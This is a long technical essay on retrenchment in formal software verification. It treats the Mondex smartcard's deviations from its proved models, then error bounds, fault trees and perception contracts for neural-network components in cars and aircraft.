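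Mondex was a smartcard that held money. NatWest, a British bank, developed it in the mid-1990s, and people in Swindon used it for everyday shopping during a trial. One card could pay another directly, so each card needed its own protection against forgery. The developers obtained level E6, the highest in the ITSEC security evaluation scheme. Level E6 requires a formal abstract model, a formal concrete model and a proof that they correspond. The developers wrote the models in Z, a specification language, and proved the refinement by hand.

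In the abstract model, a payment is a single step. This model has two security properties. "No value created" means that the total money in the purses never grows, and "All value accounted" means that the system keeps track of any money lost in transit. In the concrete model, a payment takes three messages. The receiving purse requests the money, the paying purse deducts and sends it, and the receiving purse adds it and acknowledges. If a payment breaks off at a critical point, the purse records it in a log. The bank can later compare the logs of both purses and restore the lost money.

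Four features of the real purse did not fit this refinement:

| Feature | Proved models | Real purse |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number of a transaction | grows without limit | has a maximum |
| Log of failed payments | unlimited | about five entries |
| Code that allows a purse to clear its log | different for every possible log | a hash, which different logs can share |
| Balance enquiry | cannot interrupt a payment | can arrive while money is in transit |

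The developers dealt with these features in later, semi-formal steps, which E6 allowed. Banach, Poppleton, Jeske and Stepney retrenched the features one at a time between 2005 and 2007. Stepney had co-written the original models.

### Two limits with different justifications

Banach and colleagues compare the proved purse with one whose sequence number has a maximum. The two purses behave alike until the number reaches the maximum, when the limited purse leaves it unchanged and reports that it is blocked. Under the concession, the sequence numbers may then differ and the limited purse gives this report, but all other data in the two purses still agree.

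They then choose a maximum that no customer should ever reach. The number rises by a random amount with each transaction, about 10 on average, so that its values cannot leak information to an attacker. A customer who makes 100 transactions a day uses up about 1,000 numbers a day. A 16-bit counter would block the purse after two months. They roughly estimate that a 32-bit counter would last 4,000 years, though calculating with 365-day years gives nearly 12,000. An attacker who ran one transaction per second could exhaust the 32-bit counter in less than 14 years, but would only block their own purse and lock in the money it held.

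The log cannot be made large enough in this way, because each entry needs its own space on a card with little memory, whereas one more bit doubles the range of a counter. Customers may well fill five entries. In the retrenched model, the purse blocks itself when it fills the last entry and directs the user to the bank. The concession records that the ideal purse is ready for another payment while the real one is blocked.

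Banach and colleagues argue that blocking is the right response. If another payment failed, the purse would have nowhere to record it, and the money could disappear without trace. The purse has lost nothing when its concession comes true, unlike the queue, which lost ten numbers when it overflowed.

This case also leads them to a rule for choosing between the within relation P and the concession C. They recommend P for conditions that nothing can violate (for example, nobody can switch on a switch that is already on) and C for limits that the product may reach and must then handle. Under this rule, a designer could use P to exclude the sequence-number limit but not the full log.

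### A hash accepted because failures are rare

To empty its log, a purse first sends the entries to a central archive. The archive replies with a clear code calculated from the entries it holds, and the purse wipes its log if the code matches the log's contents. The refinement proof requires this calculation to be injective, meaning that no two possible logs share a code, so a match guarantees that the archive has the right entries. The real purse uses a cryptographic hash, which condenses data into a fixed number of bits. Some logs must therefore share a code, so the function never meets its specification. Engineers accept the hash because they expect never to see it fail.

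In the retrenchment, P requires the code to match the log. The output relation O describes the normal case, in which the archive holds all the log's entries and all money is accounted for. The concession covers the case where entries are missing from the archive. The purse wipes its log anyway, and "All value accounted" no longer holds for that purse. The ideal and real purses still match, since both logs are now empty, but the concession is needed because the security property is lost.

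The concession does not limit how often a wrongful wipe may happen. Banach and colleagues set out to estimate how much likelier one is with a hash than with an injective code. They assume a hash of at least 256 bits and note that trying every code, at one per millisecond, would take many orders of magnitude longer than the age of the universe. But an attacker could also guess an injective code, so the calculation does not show how much risk the hash adds. They attach no probability to the concession and say in a footnote that they omit quantitative estimates.

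The missing figure is easy to calculate for an ideal hash, whose codes behave like random numbers. An archive with the wrong entries produces the right code with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. An attacker who guesses a thousand times a second for ten years succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶. These figures depend entirely on the hash being ideal, and Banach and colleagues concede that someone with inside knowledge of the algorithm could do better than chance. No feasible test could confirm such a small failure probability, so trust in the hash has to come from its design, whereas the sign reader's failure rate is known only from tests.

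Purses have some further protection because they normally receive clear codes at a bank over a reliable link. An attacker who forges a clear code also gains no money, although a victim may lose some.

The analysis also uncovered a more serious risk. If attackers can forge a clear code, they can probably forge other protected messages, because a small card is unlikely to contain several protection mechanisms. They could put a purse into a device that poses as the payer, have the purse request £50, and send it a forged payment message. The purse would then add £50 that nobody had paid, which violates "No value created". The original proof assumed that nobody could forge these messages, and the developers defended this assumption outside the formal work. Banach and colleagues found the connection by asking how the concession could come true. The proof obligation for clearing the log does not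 mention payments, and a careful reader of an informal note about the hash could have reasoned the same way.

### A balance enquiry during a payment

Suppose a purse holding £20 requests £5, and its owner checks the balance while the money is in transit. In the abstract model, the payment is already over, and the balance is £25 if it succeeded, but the real purse still shows £20. The designers could have made the models agree by having every enquiry cancel the payment first. A requirement ruled this out, because an impatient customer would then stop their own payment by checking the balance. The published models leave out balance enquiries.

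Banach and colleagues retrench the enquiry with an output relation and set the concession to false. The two systems must report equal balances unless a payment is on its way to the purse, in which case the balances must differ by exactly the amount in transit. If £5 is in transit and the abstract purse shows £25, the real purse may show £20 but not £19.

The same paper also solves the problem without retrenchment, using generalised forward refinement, which matches whole sequences of steps and requires the retrieve relation G only at their ends. The abstract enquiry can then come before the abstract payment, so both systems report £20. Working on the retrenchment still helped. Its simplicity encouraged Banach and colleagues to look for a step-by-step forward refinement of Mondex, which people had long thought impossible, and they found one.

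### The Tower Pattern

The retrenchments for the sequence number, the log and the hash start from the lowest of the proved models, but the security properties belong to the abstract model at the top. Mondex has three proved models, because the developers placed an intermediate one, B, between the abstract model A and the concrete model C. The Tower Pattern adds a realistic counterpart to each:

| Level | Idealised | Realistic |
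|---|---|---|
| Payment in a single step | A | F |
| Protocol with extra constraints | B | E |
| Protocol without them | C | D |

Each model refines the one above it, and retrenchments connect the two columns. Banach and colleagues build the tower from the bottom. They first write D, which is C with one realistic detail such as the limited log, and prove the retrenchment from C to D. Combining this with the refinement from B to C gives a retrenchment from B to D. A general construction then inserts E between B and D, with a retrenchment from B to E and a refinement from E to D.

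An operation of E pairs a step of B with a change in D's state. It allows the pair if the result is normal or satisfies the concession. An exception that the designer found in the lowest model therefore becomes part of an ordinary specification one level up. In the full-log case, the simplified E has an unlimited log, like B, but its purse can still become blocked, like D's.

The designers choose F by hand. For the sequence number and the log, F can be a copy of A, since a blocked purse does nothing, which A always permits. For the hash, Banach and colleagues offer two choices. One is to count untraceable money as ordinary lost money, so that F can again be a copy of A, but its readers then learn nothing about the exception. The other is to add a category for money that is lost and untraceable, and an operation that can move money into it. They call the second choice "perhaps more honest",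 and it is clearly better for a reader who wants to know what the purse can do wrong.

F, E and D form an exact refinement, so a defender of exact refinement can cite the tower as support. The tower's realistic column is what engineers would get by rewriting the specification until refinement holds. Banach and colleagues agree that the tower recovers the full rigour of exact refinement. In their view, the retrenchments add a separation of concerns, because a team can prove the payment protocol first, deal with full logs afterwards, and still have a formal link between the two versions. They expect that working in this order with refinement alone would require expensive reworking, but they do not measure the cost of either approach.

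### From continuous to digital control

Retrenchment can also relate the continuous and digital controllers from the first section, for which Banach and colleagues use the retrieve relation |x_C − x_D| ≤ ε. With A = 1 instead of −1 and no external signal, a step of 0.1 seconds multiplies x_C by about 1.1052 and x_D by 1.1, so the new difference is

1.1052·x_C − 1.1·x_D = 1.1·(x_C − x_D) + 0.0052·x_C

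Let ε be 0.05, and let P require |x_C| ≤ 1. The new difference is then at most 1.1 × 0.05 + 0.0052 = 0.0602. The retrieve relation may fail, but the designer can prove a retrenchment with the concession |x_C′ − x_D′| ≤ 0.0602. This bound covers only one step, because the obligation for the next step again assumes that the states are within 0.05 of each other. The 2007 example gives no absolute error bounds, so an engineer cannot tell from it how far apart the two systems will be after a minute.

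Banach, Zhu and colleagues (2011), in *Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step*, calculate such a bound for a train that brakes to a halt. In the continuous design, the deceleration increases steadily. In the digital version it stays constant for a short period T and then increases by a_D·T. Let τ be the stopping time. From a theorem about differential equations, they derive that the positions and speeds of the two trains differ throughout the stop by at most

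e^τ · a_D · T · τ

The difference in position grows during the stop, so a fixed tolerance in G would not hold throughout. They therefore set G to true and treat the whole stop as one step. P requires both trains to start at the same position and speed, with similar braking signals. O contains the bound, and C is false.

The bound is valid but can be extremely loose. For a train that travels at 20 metres per second and stops in 40 seconds, with 400 braking periods, the exact solutions put the two stopping points 0.33 metres apart. With time in seconds, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁶ metres, more than two light years. The bound depends on the unit of time because the formula uses one limit for both position and speed. If the unit is 40 seconds, the bound on position falls to 10.8 metres, which an engineer could use. Banach and colleagues call one of their estimates "rather crude" and note that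 shorter braking periods can make the bound as small as desired.

The 2011 work replaces an unspecified error with a number, which it derives from the theory of differential equations. A control engineer could do the same calculation without retrenchment and attach it to the design as a note. Retrenchment gives the calculation a defined place between refinements of the continuous model and refinements of the digital one, although the paper only sketches those refinements.

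### Fault trees and tools

Safety engineers already record exceptions formally in fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of component faults that can cause it. In 2006 Banach and Bozzano proposed generating fault trees mechanically from retrenchments between a system without faults and one with them.

A small invented example illustrates the idea. A pump should stop when either of two sensors reports that a tank is full. The concession for each sensor says that it may miss a full tank if it is stuck. The concession for the pump says that it may keep running if neither sensor reports, or if its switch has jammed. Substituting the sensors' concessions into the pump's gives

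pump runs on ⇒ switch jammed ∨ (sensor 1 stuck ∧ sensor 2 stuck)

This formula is a fault tree written on one line. A program could not derive it from an informal note such as "sensors sometimes stick." Deriving fault trees is probably the clearest practical use for a concession, because safety engineers already know how to read them. But someone must first list each component's faults.

Tool support for retrenchment has not gone beyond prototypes. Fraser and Banach built a toolkit called Frog, in which users can configure the proof obligations. In 2011 Banach and colleagues still wrote only that such tools might eventually include continuous models like the train's. Refinement has better tool support. According to Banach and colleagues, another group checked a reduced version of the Mondex refinement by machine and found some minor omissions in the original proof. This took about a month,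 though the group already had long experience with such proofs.

### What a written note cannot do

Mondex gives only weak evidence that retrenchment helps a development. The purse reached E6 without it, and the retrenchments came years after the design was finished. The studies of the sequence number, the log and the hash each conclude that the existing design is acceptable, and none reports a change to the purse. Each study also treats only one difference, while the real purse has a limited counter, a limited log and a hash together.

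The evidence is not independent either, because retrenchment's inventors co-wrote all four Mondex studies and Banach also led the train study. Stepney worked on the original Mondex project, which brings some outside knowledge to those studies, and one co-author of the train study worked at the telecommunications company Alcatel-Lucent Shanghai Bell. But the train is a deliberately simple textbook problem, and none of these studies describes a company that chose retrenchment for a product still under development.

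The arguments that justify the purse's exceptions do not depend on retrenchment. Anyone could write in a note that a 32-bit counter lasts for thousands of years, or that a purse with a full log should stop. Banach and colleagues reply that the concession gives reviewers a specific formula to examine, whereas a development based only on refinement has nowhere to state the exception. The benefit is real but modest, because a numbered list of known limitations would also give reviewers something specific to examine.

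The proof obligation in retrenchment checks that the listed exceptions are the only differences between the two models within the cases it covers, which a written note cannot do. Suppose a note records that the purse blocks itself when its log is full, but the designer's model of the limited purse also resets the balance to zero, by mistake, when it fills the last log entry. The proof would fail because the concession requires the two balances to be equal, even though the note would still be true. The value of this check depends on how often designers make such mistakes, which cannot be determined from the Mondex studies because they started from a finished and carefully reviewed design.

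Researchers could test whether writing down exceptions helps by running a controlled comparison. Several teams would receive the same proved refinement and the same list of realistic limits. Some would describe the differences in notes, others would write retrenchments, and others would rewrite the specification and refine it exactly. The organisers would plant faults in the realistic models, such as a balance that resets or a purse that accepts payments with a full log, and count how many faults each team found and how many hours it needed. Halfway through, they would change a requirement, for example by doubling the size of the log, and measure the rework. The teams should have no connection with retrenchment's inventors and should settle their exceptions before seeing the realistic models. If the teams with notes found as many faults as the retrenchment teams in less time, the case for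 retrenchment in ordinary projects would be hard to defend.

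## Can a learned component's exceptions be stated in advance?

The Mondex designers could list how the real purse differed from its model because they had chosen its counter, log and hash. Retrenchment needs such a list for its within relation P and concession C. Nobody chooses a neural network's errors, so its designers would first have to find where it fails and then describe those failures in a formula.

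### A camera that estimates distance

The following example is invented. A car's camera takes ten images a second, and a network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from each one. It outputs the estimate in metres and a flag, which is LOW if the network's confidence is low and OK otherwise. The abstract system is an ideal sensor that outputs the true distance. Each system stores its latest distance, u for the ideal sensor and v for the network. The abstract input i is the true distance, and the concrete input j is the image. The designer chooses

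G: |v − u| ≤ 0.5

P: j is a daylight image of a scene whose nearest obstacle is i metres away, and i < 60

C: |v′ − u′| ≤ 5 ∧ flag = LOW

Every new image overwrites the stored distance, so the old value has no influence. If g(j) is the network's estimate, the proof obligation reduces to the condition that, for every i and j that satisfy P,

|g(j) − i| ≤ 0.5 ∨ ( |g(j) − i| ≤ 5 ∧ flag(j) = LOW )

The concession does not identify the difficult images, just as the concession for the Mondex hash does not identify the logs that share a code. It would still be useful if the obligation were true, because an estimate of 30 metres in daylight would then mean that the obstacle is at least 29.5 metres away if the flag is OK, and at least 25 metres away if the flag is LOW.

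The car can check only some of these conditions while it drives:

| Condition | Can the car check it? |
|---|---|
| Daylight | Yes, with a light sensor and an agreed threshold |
| True distance under 60 m | No, it has only the estimate |
| Flag is LOW | Yes, the flag is an output |
| Error at most 0.5 m or 5 m | Only with a second sensor that measures distance |

An obstacle 80 metres away could produce an estimate of 40 metres, and comparing that with the 60-metre limit would not show that P is false. This error is fairly harmless for braking, because the car only slows down too early.

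Successive images allow a partial check of the error. At 20 metres per second, the car gets 2 metres closer to a stationary obstacle between two images. If both estimates are within 0.5 metres of the truth, the second is 1 to 3 metres smaller than the first. Any other change shows that at least one estimate is off by more than 0.5 metres. But a network that places the obstacle 10 metres too far away in every image passes this check.

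Testing cannot prove the obligation, because it applies to every image that satisfies P. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels. Tests that find no failures bound the failure rate, as in a statistical contract, but a single failure makes the obligation false. Suppose a white lorry stands 20 metres away against a bright sky, and the network outputs 58 metres with the flag OK. The designer could change P to exclude white lorries against bright skies, but no number of tests can show that the list of exclusions is complete.

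A verifier such as Marabou can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but it needs a formula that describes them. Nobody can write a formula over pixels for "an image of a scene whose nearest obstacle is i metres away", because it would have to cover every kind of obstacle, surface and light. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore see no sense in proving anything about how a real scene turns into an image. Researchers have verified networks together with a formal model of the camera, but the largest case that Hsieh and colleagues knew of used black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels.

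### Calculating which errors the controller tolerates

Hsieh and colleagues start from the controller instead. It is ordinary code, and the vehicle's movement follows known equations, so an engineer can calculate which network errors the rest of the system tolerates, even without being able to predict the network's errors.

Their first case study is a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane at 2.8 metres per second. LaneNet, a published network, detects the lane in images of 512 by 256 pixels, and further software uses its output to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The researchers replace this chain with a function M, which assigns a set M(x) of permitted estimates to each true state x of the car. If the chain's estimates always lie in M(x), whatever the light and the road surface, then a safety proof for the car with M also holds for the car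 with the network. This is the condition f(x) ∈ Allowed(x) from the first section, except that x is now the car's state instead of an image, and the controller, instead of a human judge, determines the limits of the allowed set.

To build M, they divide the car's positions and angles into cells. In each cell, they use labelled images to fit a linear formula A·z* + b for the estimate that the network typically gives when the correct reading is z*. An optimisation program then finds the nearest estimate that would make the controller violate an invariant, a condition that must remain true after every step. In this case, the invariant is that the car's combined deviation in distance and angle does not grow. The radius r is slightly smaller than the distance to that harmful estimate, so

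M(x) = { z : ‖z − (A·z* + b)‖ ≤ r }

In a simplified version with one number, suppose the car is 1 metre from the lane centre, the network typically outputs 0.9, and the nearest harmful estimate is 0.6. The radius is then just under 0.3. It depends on the network's typical output and on what the controller would do with a wrong estimate.

A checker for C programs confirmed that the controller code preserves the invariant when M replaces the network. The researchers could only measure how often the network's estimates stay within M, which they call precision. They collected at least 300 simulated images per cell, by day and at dawn, on roads with two, four and six lanes. With 300 images, they can be 90 per cent confident that a cell's true precision is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. On the finest grid, several of the 160 cells exceeded 90 per cent precision.

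The cells with low precision fall into two groups. Precision was close to zero near the lane centre, but this was mostly harmless, because the deviation there is so small that almost any error increases it. Precision in these cells recovered when the researchers used an invariant that only keeps the deviation below a fixed limit. It remained low in two corners of the map, where the car is far to one side and points away from the centre. The pattern was much the same under the first invariant for a robot that drives between rows of maize or tobacco. An engineer can write down the condition "far to one side and pointing outwards", so this is good evidence that some failures of a vision system follow a usable predicate.

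Hsieh and colleagues go too far, however, when they call the whole system safe in the cells with a precision above 90 per cent. They reason that M probably contains all of the network's estimates there, but at a precision of 90 per cent, one estimate in ten falls outside M. The controller takes ten steps a second, so this happens once a second on average. Many of these estimates may be harmless, since only the nearest harmful one determines the radius, but the proof does not cover them. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn against treating precision as a probability of safety.

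### Contracts that a program writes

Balls are a crude shape for a set of acceptable errors. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, use logical formulas instead. A perception contract is a formula about the true values and the estimates. Whenever it holds, the controller can act on the estimates without violating the invariant. A learning program proposes a formula that covers all acceptable training examples. A solver looks for a harmful estimate that the formula allows, and the program revises the formula until the solver finds none. Sometimes the solver returned only false counterexamples, and the researchers accepted the contract while acknowledging that they had not strictly proved it.

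One of their contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the lane centre and heading back towards it at an angle of 0.10 to 0.16 radians. Let y and θ be the true position and heading, and d and ψ the estimates, whose correct values are −y and −θ. The contract is

if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163
then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415
else θ + ψ < 0.132

If the distance estimate is exact, this simplifies to θ + ψ < 0.132. The heading estimate may then be wrong by almost 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees) in the direction that makes the car steer outwards, and by any amount in the other direction. The conf(ε) relation would limit the error equally in both directions.

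Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, even after studying the network's errors on thousands of images. People may therefore be able to state exceptions in advance, but only with a program's help. This weakens retrenchment's defence against triviality, which relies on people inspecting the relations. A reviewer can follow the formula above with some effort, but each region has its own formula, and the longest for this car has 11 branches.

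For the same car, they compared their contracts with the earlier abstractions in 40 regions. A region counts as safe if every training image in it led to an acceptable action.

| | Approximate abstractions | Perception contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 40 | 38 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 93.7 s |
| Acceptable training estimates covered, safe regions | 94.7% | 100% |
| Acceptable training estimates covered, unsafe regions | 50.9% | 100% |
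| Precision on new images, safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Precision on new images, unsafe regions | 56.8% | 96.4% |

These contracts use only the differences between true and estimated values. For contracts that could use all four values separately, the tables list results for 26 of the 30 safe regions at constant speed, although the text claims all 30.

In another evaluation, the researchers used images from 800 simulated drives and compared each contract's result with whether the estimate preserved the invariant. The two agreed for 99.9 per cent of images in the safe regions but only 79.6 per cent in the unsafe ones, so the contracts are least reliable where exceptions are most common. Even a correct contract does not make the network safe in those regions. Astorga and colleagues state that the system is unsafe with its current network and that some training images show the car leaving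 the road.

### Conditions derived without the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive the condition without data. Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's distance from a taxiway's centre line and its angle to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The researchers model the controller and the aircraft's movement with finitely many states and let the network's estimates take any value. A program traces each violation back to the estimates that led to it and forbids them. The result is the weakest assumption, which a network satisfies if and only if it keeps the modelled aircraft safe.

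In the coarsest version of the model, distance and angle each have three values. Suppose the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. Only a left turn is safe, and three of the nine possible estimates produce a left turn: the correct estimate, one that places the aircraft near the line, and one that gives its direction as roughly straight. An error of several metres can therefore be acceptable.

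The researchers also ran the network on 11,108 images and put its error rates into a probabilistic model. At these rates, the network's estimate in the situation just described is completely correct with a probability of only 0.31, but acceptable with a probability of 0.74. In the remaining 26 per cent of cases, the controller goes straight on or turns right, and the aircraft exceeds a limit. Judging estimates by their consequences makes more than half of the errors acceptable, but far too many unacceptable ones remain.

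The assumptions stay small as the model grows. With 303 possible estimates, the assumption that refers only to estimates has 301 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that their industrial partner uses the derived conditions to work out requirements for the network.

All three studies can state in advance which errors are acceptable, but not which ones the network will make. Retrenchment requires both because its obligation is a claim about the actual component.

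### Checks without the true value

Checking an estimate against a perception contract takes about 0.003 seconds, which is fast enough for monitoring, but it requires the true position and heading, which a car on a public road does not have. Astorga and colleagues therefore propose monitoring in special environments with extra position sensors. A contract can catch errors that do no harm at the time. In one of their images, LaneNet detects two lanes on a three-lane road, and the car wrongly keeps its heading. This violates the invariant at a higher speed but not at low speed, and the contract rejects the estimate in both cases.

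The assumption that refers only to estimates can serve as a monitor on a working aircraft. It needs no second sensor because the model contains the aircraft's starting position and the exact effect of each command. The monitor uses dead reckoning, calculating the commands from the estimates and the position from the commands. A gust of wind that is missing from the model could therefore invalidate the guarantee.

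When the network violates the assumption, the monitored system aborts. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate that the probability of an abort approaches 1 over long runs, though more slowly for a more accurate network. An aircraft can usually stop and wait for help while taxiing, but not when it is about to land.

Another approach works backwards from the estimate to the true value. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn a function that outputs a set of values containing the true one with high probability. For the invented camera, an estimate of 30 metres might give a range of 27 to 32 metres, and the braking software would use 27. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a related method that calculates in advance which true states are compatible with an estimate, then uses a heuristic to select one of them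 for the controller according to risk. Neither method needs the true value while the system runs, but someone still has to show that the ranges learned from data hold under new conditions.

Researchers have also begun to calculate when a vision system works, which comes close to deriving P. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended contracts from lane keeping, with three state variables, to flight control, with six and twelve. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) used such contracts to find the environmental conditions under which an automated landing system remains stable, and tried this with rendered images and pictures from Google Earth. The method requires environments that a finite list of numbers can describe, such as the brightness and direction of the light, so it covers a reflection from a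 wet runway only if someone has included it in the list.

A newer alternative replaces the camera and network with a learned model of the estimates they produce. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines such a model with the controller and the equations of motion, keeps the model's random inputs within fixed bounds, and verifies the combined system. The proof covers every observation the learned model can generate, but it doesn't show that the real camera produces no others, a step that Hsieh and colleagues also leave unproved.

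### Errors outside the list

An attacker can choose images that no list of natural conditions describes. In the camera example, a pattern on the back of a lorry might make the network output 58 metres instead of 20 in full daylight and set the flag to OK. The designer could add "nobody has tampered with the scene" to P, but the car cannot check this. Hsieh and colleagues argue that a whole control system can recover from occasional misreadings because natural images change smoothly, but an attacker's pattern stays on the lorry, so every image may produce the same error. The assumptions in Păsăreanu and colleagues' work cover attacks on the camera because those assumptions allow for arbitrarily wrong estimates, but an attacker can then force the system to abort.

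Networks can also make confident errors on images unlike their training data. The camera's flag comes from the same network as the estimate, and training on familiar images does not ensure that the flag will switch to LOW on an unfamiliar one. Designers can add an out-of-distribution detector, a program that raises an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data. "The detector has raised no alarm" would be a convenient condition for P because the car can check it.

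Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of unfamiliar images and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of familiar ones (again invented figures). At ten images a second, a false alarm occurs every ten seconds on average. A less sensitive setting reduces these alarms but misses more of the unfamiliar images. If the detector is a learned component, its errors need a contract too. Even a perfect detector would not be enough, because the network can be badly wrong on a familiar image.

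The main difficulty for retrenchment is that the conditions a car can check, such as daylight or a silent detector, do not guarantee a small error. Conditions such as a perception contract do guarantee a safe action, but they refer to true values that the car cannot observe.

### Tasks without a specification

A concession about wrong answers can be precise only if people agree on which answers are right. In the camera example, a laser can measure the true distance, but other tasks have no such reference. Whether a picture shows a pedestrian can depend on whether the viewer counts a person in a car doorway or a child in a pushchair. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues describe an error that remains even for the best possible classifier if people label the same image differently.

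Even then, an engineer may be able to specify the system around the network. Hsieh and colleagues observe that a lane is hard to define in terms of pixels, but that "stay within the lane" is a clear requirement for a car. The same reasoning partly works for pedestrians. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If a stationary pedestrian becomes visible 20 metres ahead, the car has one second, or ten images, before it must brake. The engineer could then derive a requirement that the network detect the pedestrian in at least one of those ten images. This tolerates nine misses, but the engineer still has to define "pedestrian", and the network may miss a person in unusual clothing in all ten images.

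This approach fails for a program that writes answers to open questions. An engineer can use a car's equations of motion to calculate the harm of a controller error, but nobody has equations for what a reader will do with a written answer. Designers can state exact conditions for parts of the task, such as a maximum length or a ban on citing documents that do not exist, but an answer can meet all of them and still be bad.

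### A test that could settle the dispute

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no paper that applies retrenchment itself to a learned component. The top result, the smart-card counter by Déharbe and colleagues, has no learned component. The search did not cover journals or conference proceedings, so an example may exist elsewhere. In such a retrenchment, a perception contract could define the normal result and a calculated operating domain could serve as P, but the designer would have to add a concession for estimates that violate the contract.

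An experiment with the distance camera could show whether its exceptions can be stated in advance. The developers would publish G, P and C before anyone collected the test images. An independent team would drive in cities and weather that the developers had not used, with a laser scanner recording the true distances. A second team would try to cause wrong estimates with printed patterns. For each image, the organisers would record whether P held, whether the estimate was within 0.5 metres, and whether the concession C held.

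The most important figures would be the share of images that satisfy P and the share of those images with an unlisted failure, where neither the normal result nor the concession holds. Suppose 4 per cent of all estimates are off by more than 0.5 metres. If P holds for 80 per cent of images and, in every new city, only 0.01 per cent of these show an unlisted failure, then the developers' predicates describe the network's errors well. If the share of unlisted failures within P stays near 3 per cent, the predicates barely separate good estimates from bad ones. Results for natural scenes and for attacks should be reported separately, because the predicates might work only for natural scenes. Repeating the experiment with several networks would show whether developers can write useful exceptions or have to rely on the failure rate alone, though it would not prove the obligation for every image.

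## Do the guarantees survive long runs and assembly into systems?

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 distance estimates in an hour, and the braking software acts on all of them. The car's builders therefore need a guarantee that covers the whole drive and the whole car, not just the camera. Exact refinement covers whole runs because each step ends in a state from which the proof can continue. Retrenchment and statistical contracts usually cover a single step, and approximate refinement covers a run only if one tolerance holds throughout.

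### The queue after its eleventh number

Take the capped queue with the overflow state Oflow and the operation reset, and the unlimited multiset that is its specification. Banach and colleagues follow both through this run:

| Queue operation | Queue afterwards | Multiset afterwards | Relation after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| put(1) to put(10) | [1, …, 10] | {1, …, 10} | G holds |
| put(11) | Oflow | {1, …, 11} | only the concession C holds |
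| reset | empty | has no such operation | none |

The induction behind refinement needs G to hold before every step. After put(11), only C holds, so the induction stops there. The within relation P must also hold at every step, so the induction can stop even while G holds. For instance, a get on an empty queue falls outside P.

After the reset the queue is empty, and G pairs it with the empty multiset. A new matched run can begin there, but no step takes the multiset from eleven numbers to none. Banach and colleagues compare this jump to quantum tunnelling and call a match with such holes a punctured simulation. In their second example, the hole is in the concrete system. The multiset holds the numbers 1 to 11 and outputs 2. The remaining ten numbers would fit into a queue, so G pairs this multiset with some queue states, but the concrete system cannot reach any of them from Oflow in a single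 step.

The induction works as usual between the holes, so a property of the multiset carries over to the queue if it can be proved for each matched stretch without relying on earlier ones. For example, the queue never outputs a number that nobody put in, because each stretch starts with both stores empty. But the queue does not keep every number until someone takes it out, because eleven numbers disappear between the overflow and the reset.

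### Recovery steps that restore the match

Extra conditions can restore a guarantee about whole runs. Banach and Poppleton, in *Sharp Retrenchment, Modulated Refinement and Simulation*, show that special cases of sharp retrenchment keep various parts of what simulation provides. But Banach and colleagues caution that general restrictions of this kind tend to be of limited use, because they don't account for the many retrenchments that depart from refinement only in edge cases.

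A condition made for one system can do better. For the queue, a designer could give the multiset a reset operation that empties it, and let R(u, v) mean that v is Oflow. The designer then proves two further conditions:

C(u′, v′, o, p; i, j, u, v) ⇒ R(u′, v′)

R(u, v) ∧ stepC(v, j, v′, p) ⇒ ∃u′, o ( stepA(u, j, u′, o) ∧ (G(u′, v′) ∨ R(u′, v′)) )

Every exception must lead to a pair of states in R. From any pair in R, every concrete step must have an abstract step that restores G or stays in R. The induction then works with "G or R" in place of G. The only step from Oflow is reset, which empties both stores, so both conditions hold. So every run of the queue in which nobody calls get on an empty store has a matching run of the new multiset.

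This repair adds to the specification an operation that deletes everything. It also doesn't guarantee recovery, since the user may never call reset. Banach and colleagues expect termination arguments to work better here than invariant arguments, though only case by case. A termination argument needs a quantity that falls with every step until G holds again. For an electronic purse with a full log, this could be the number of entries the purse has yet to send to the archive.

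Exceptions also affect neighbouring components. Suppose a payroll program takes its records from the store. If the store is empty, the program receives the word EMPTY instead of a number. A retrenchment of the payroll program whose P requires a number does not cover this case, although this is when the program most needs checking. The number of cases also doubles with every component that can be in an exception. Banach and colleagues note that combined concessions can easily include many unproductive cases, and that designers can control this by adding facts from the left-hand side of the obligation to O and C.

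### How an error grows from step to step

An ε-approximate simulation covers runs of any length, but an engineer first has to find an ε that works for every step. Let F be one step of the ideal system and F̃ one step of the real one, with states x_C and x_D as in the digital controller. Let e(k) be the distance between the two states after k steps. Suppose that F multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ, and that F̃ differs from F by at most η when both start from the same state. (This η is unrelated to the verifier's margin in the Segway study.) Then

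e(k+1) = |F(x_C) − F̃(x_D)|
≤ |F(x_C) − F(x_D)| + |F(x_D) − F̃(x_D)|
≤ λ·e(k) + η

The first term is the old error after one more step, and the second is the new error. If both systems start in the same state, repeating the calculation gives

e(k) ≤ η·(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵏ⁻¹)

With η = 0.05, the bound depends almost entirely on λ:

| Steps | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
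| 50 | 0.497 | 2.5 | 58 |
| 100 | just under 0.5 | 5 | 6,890 |

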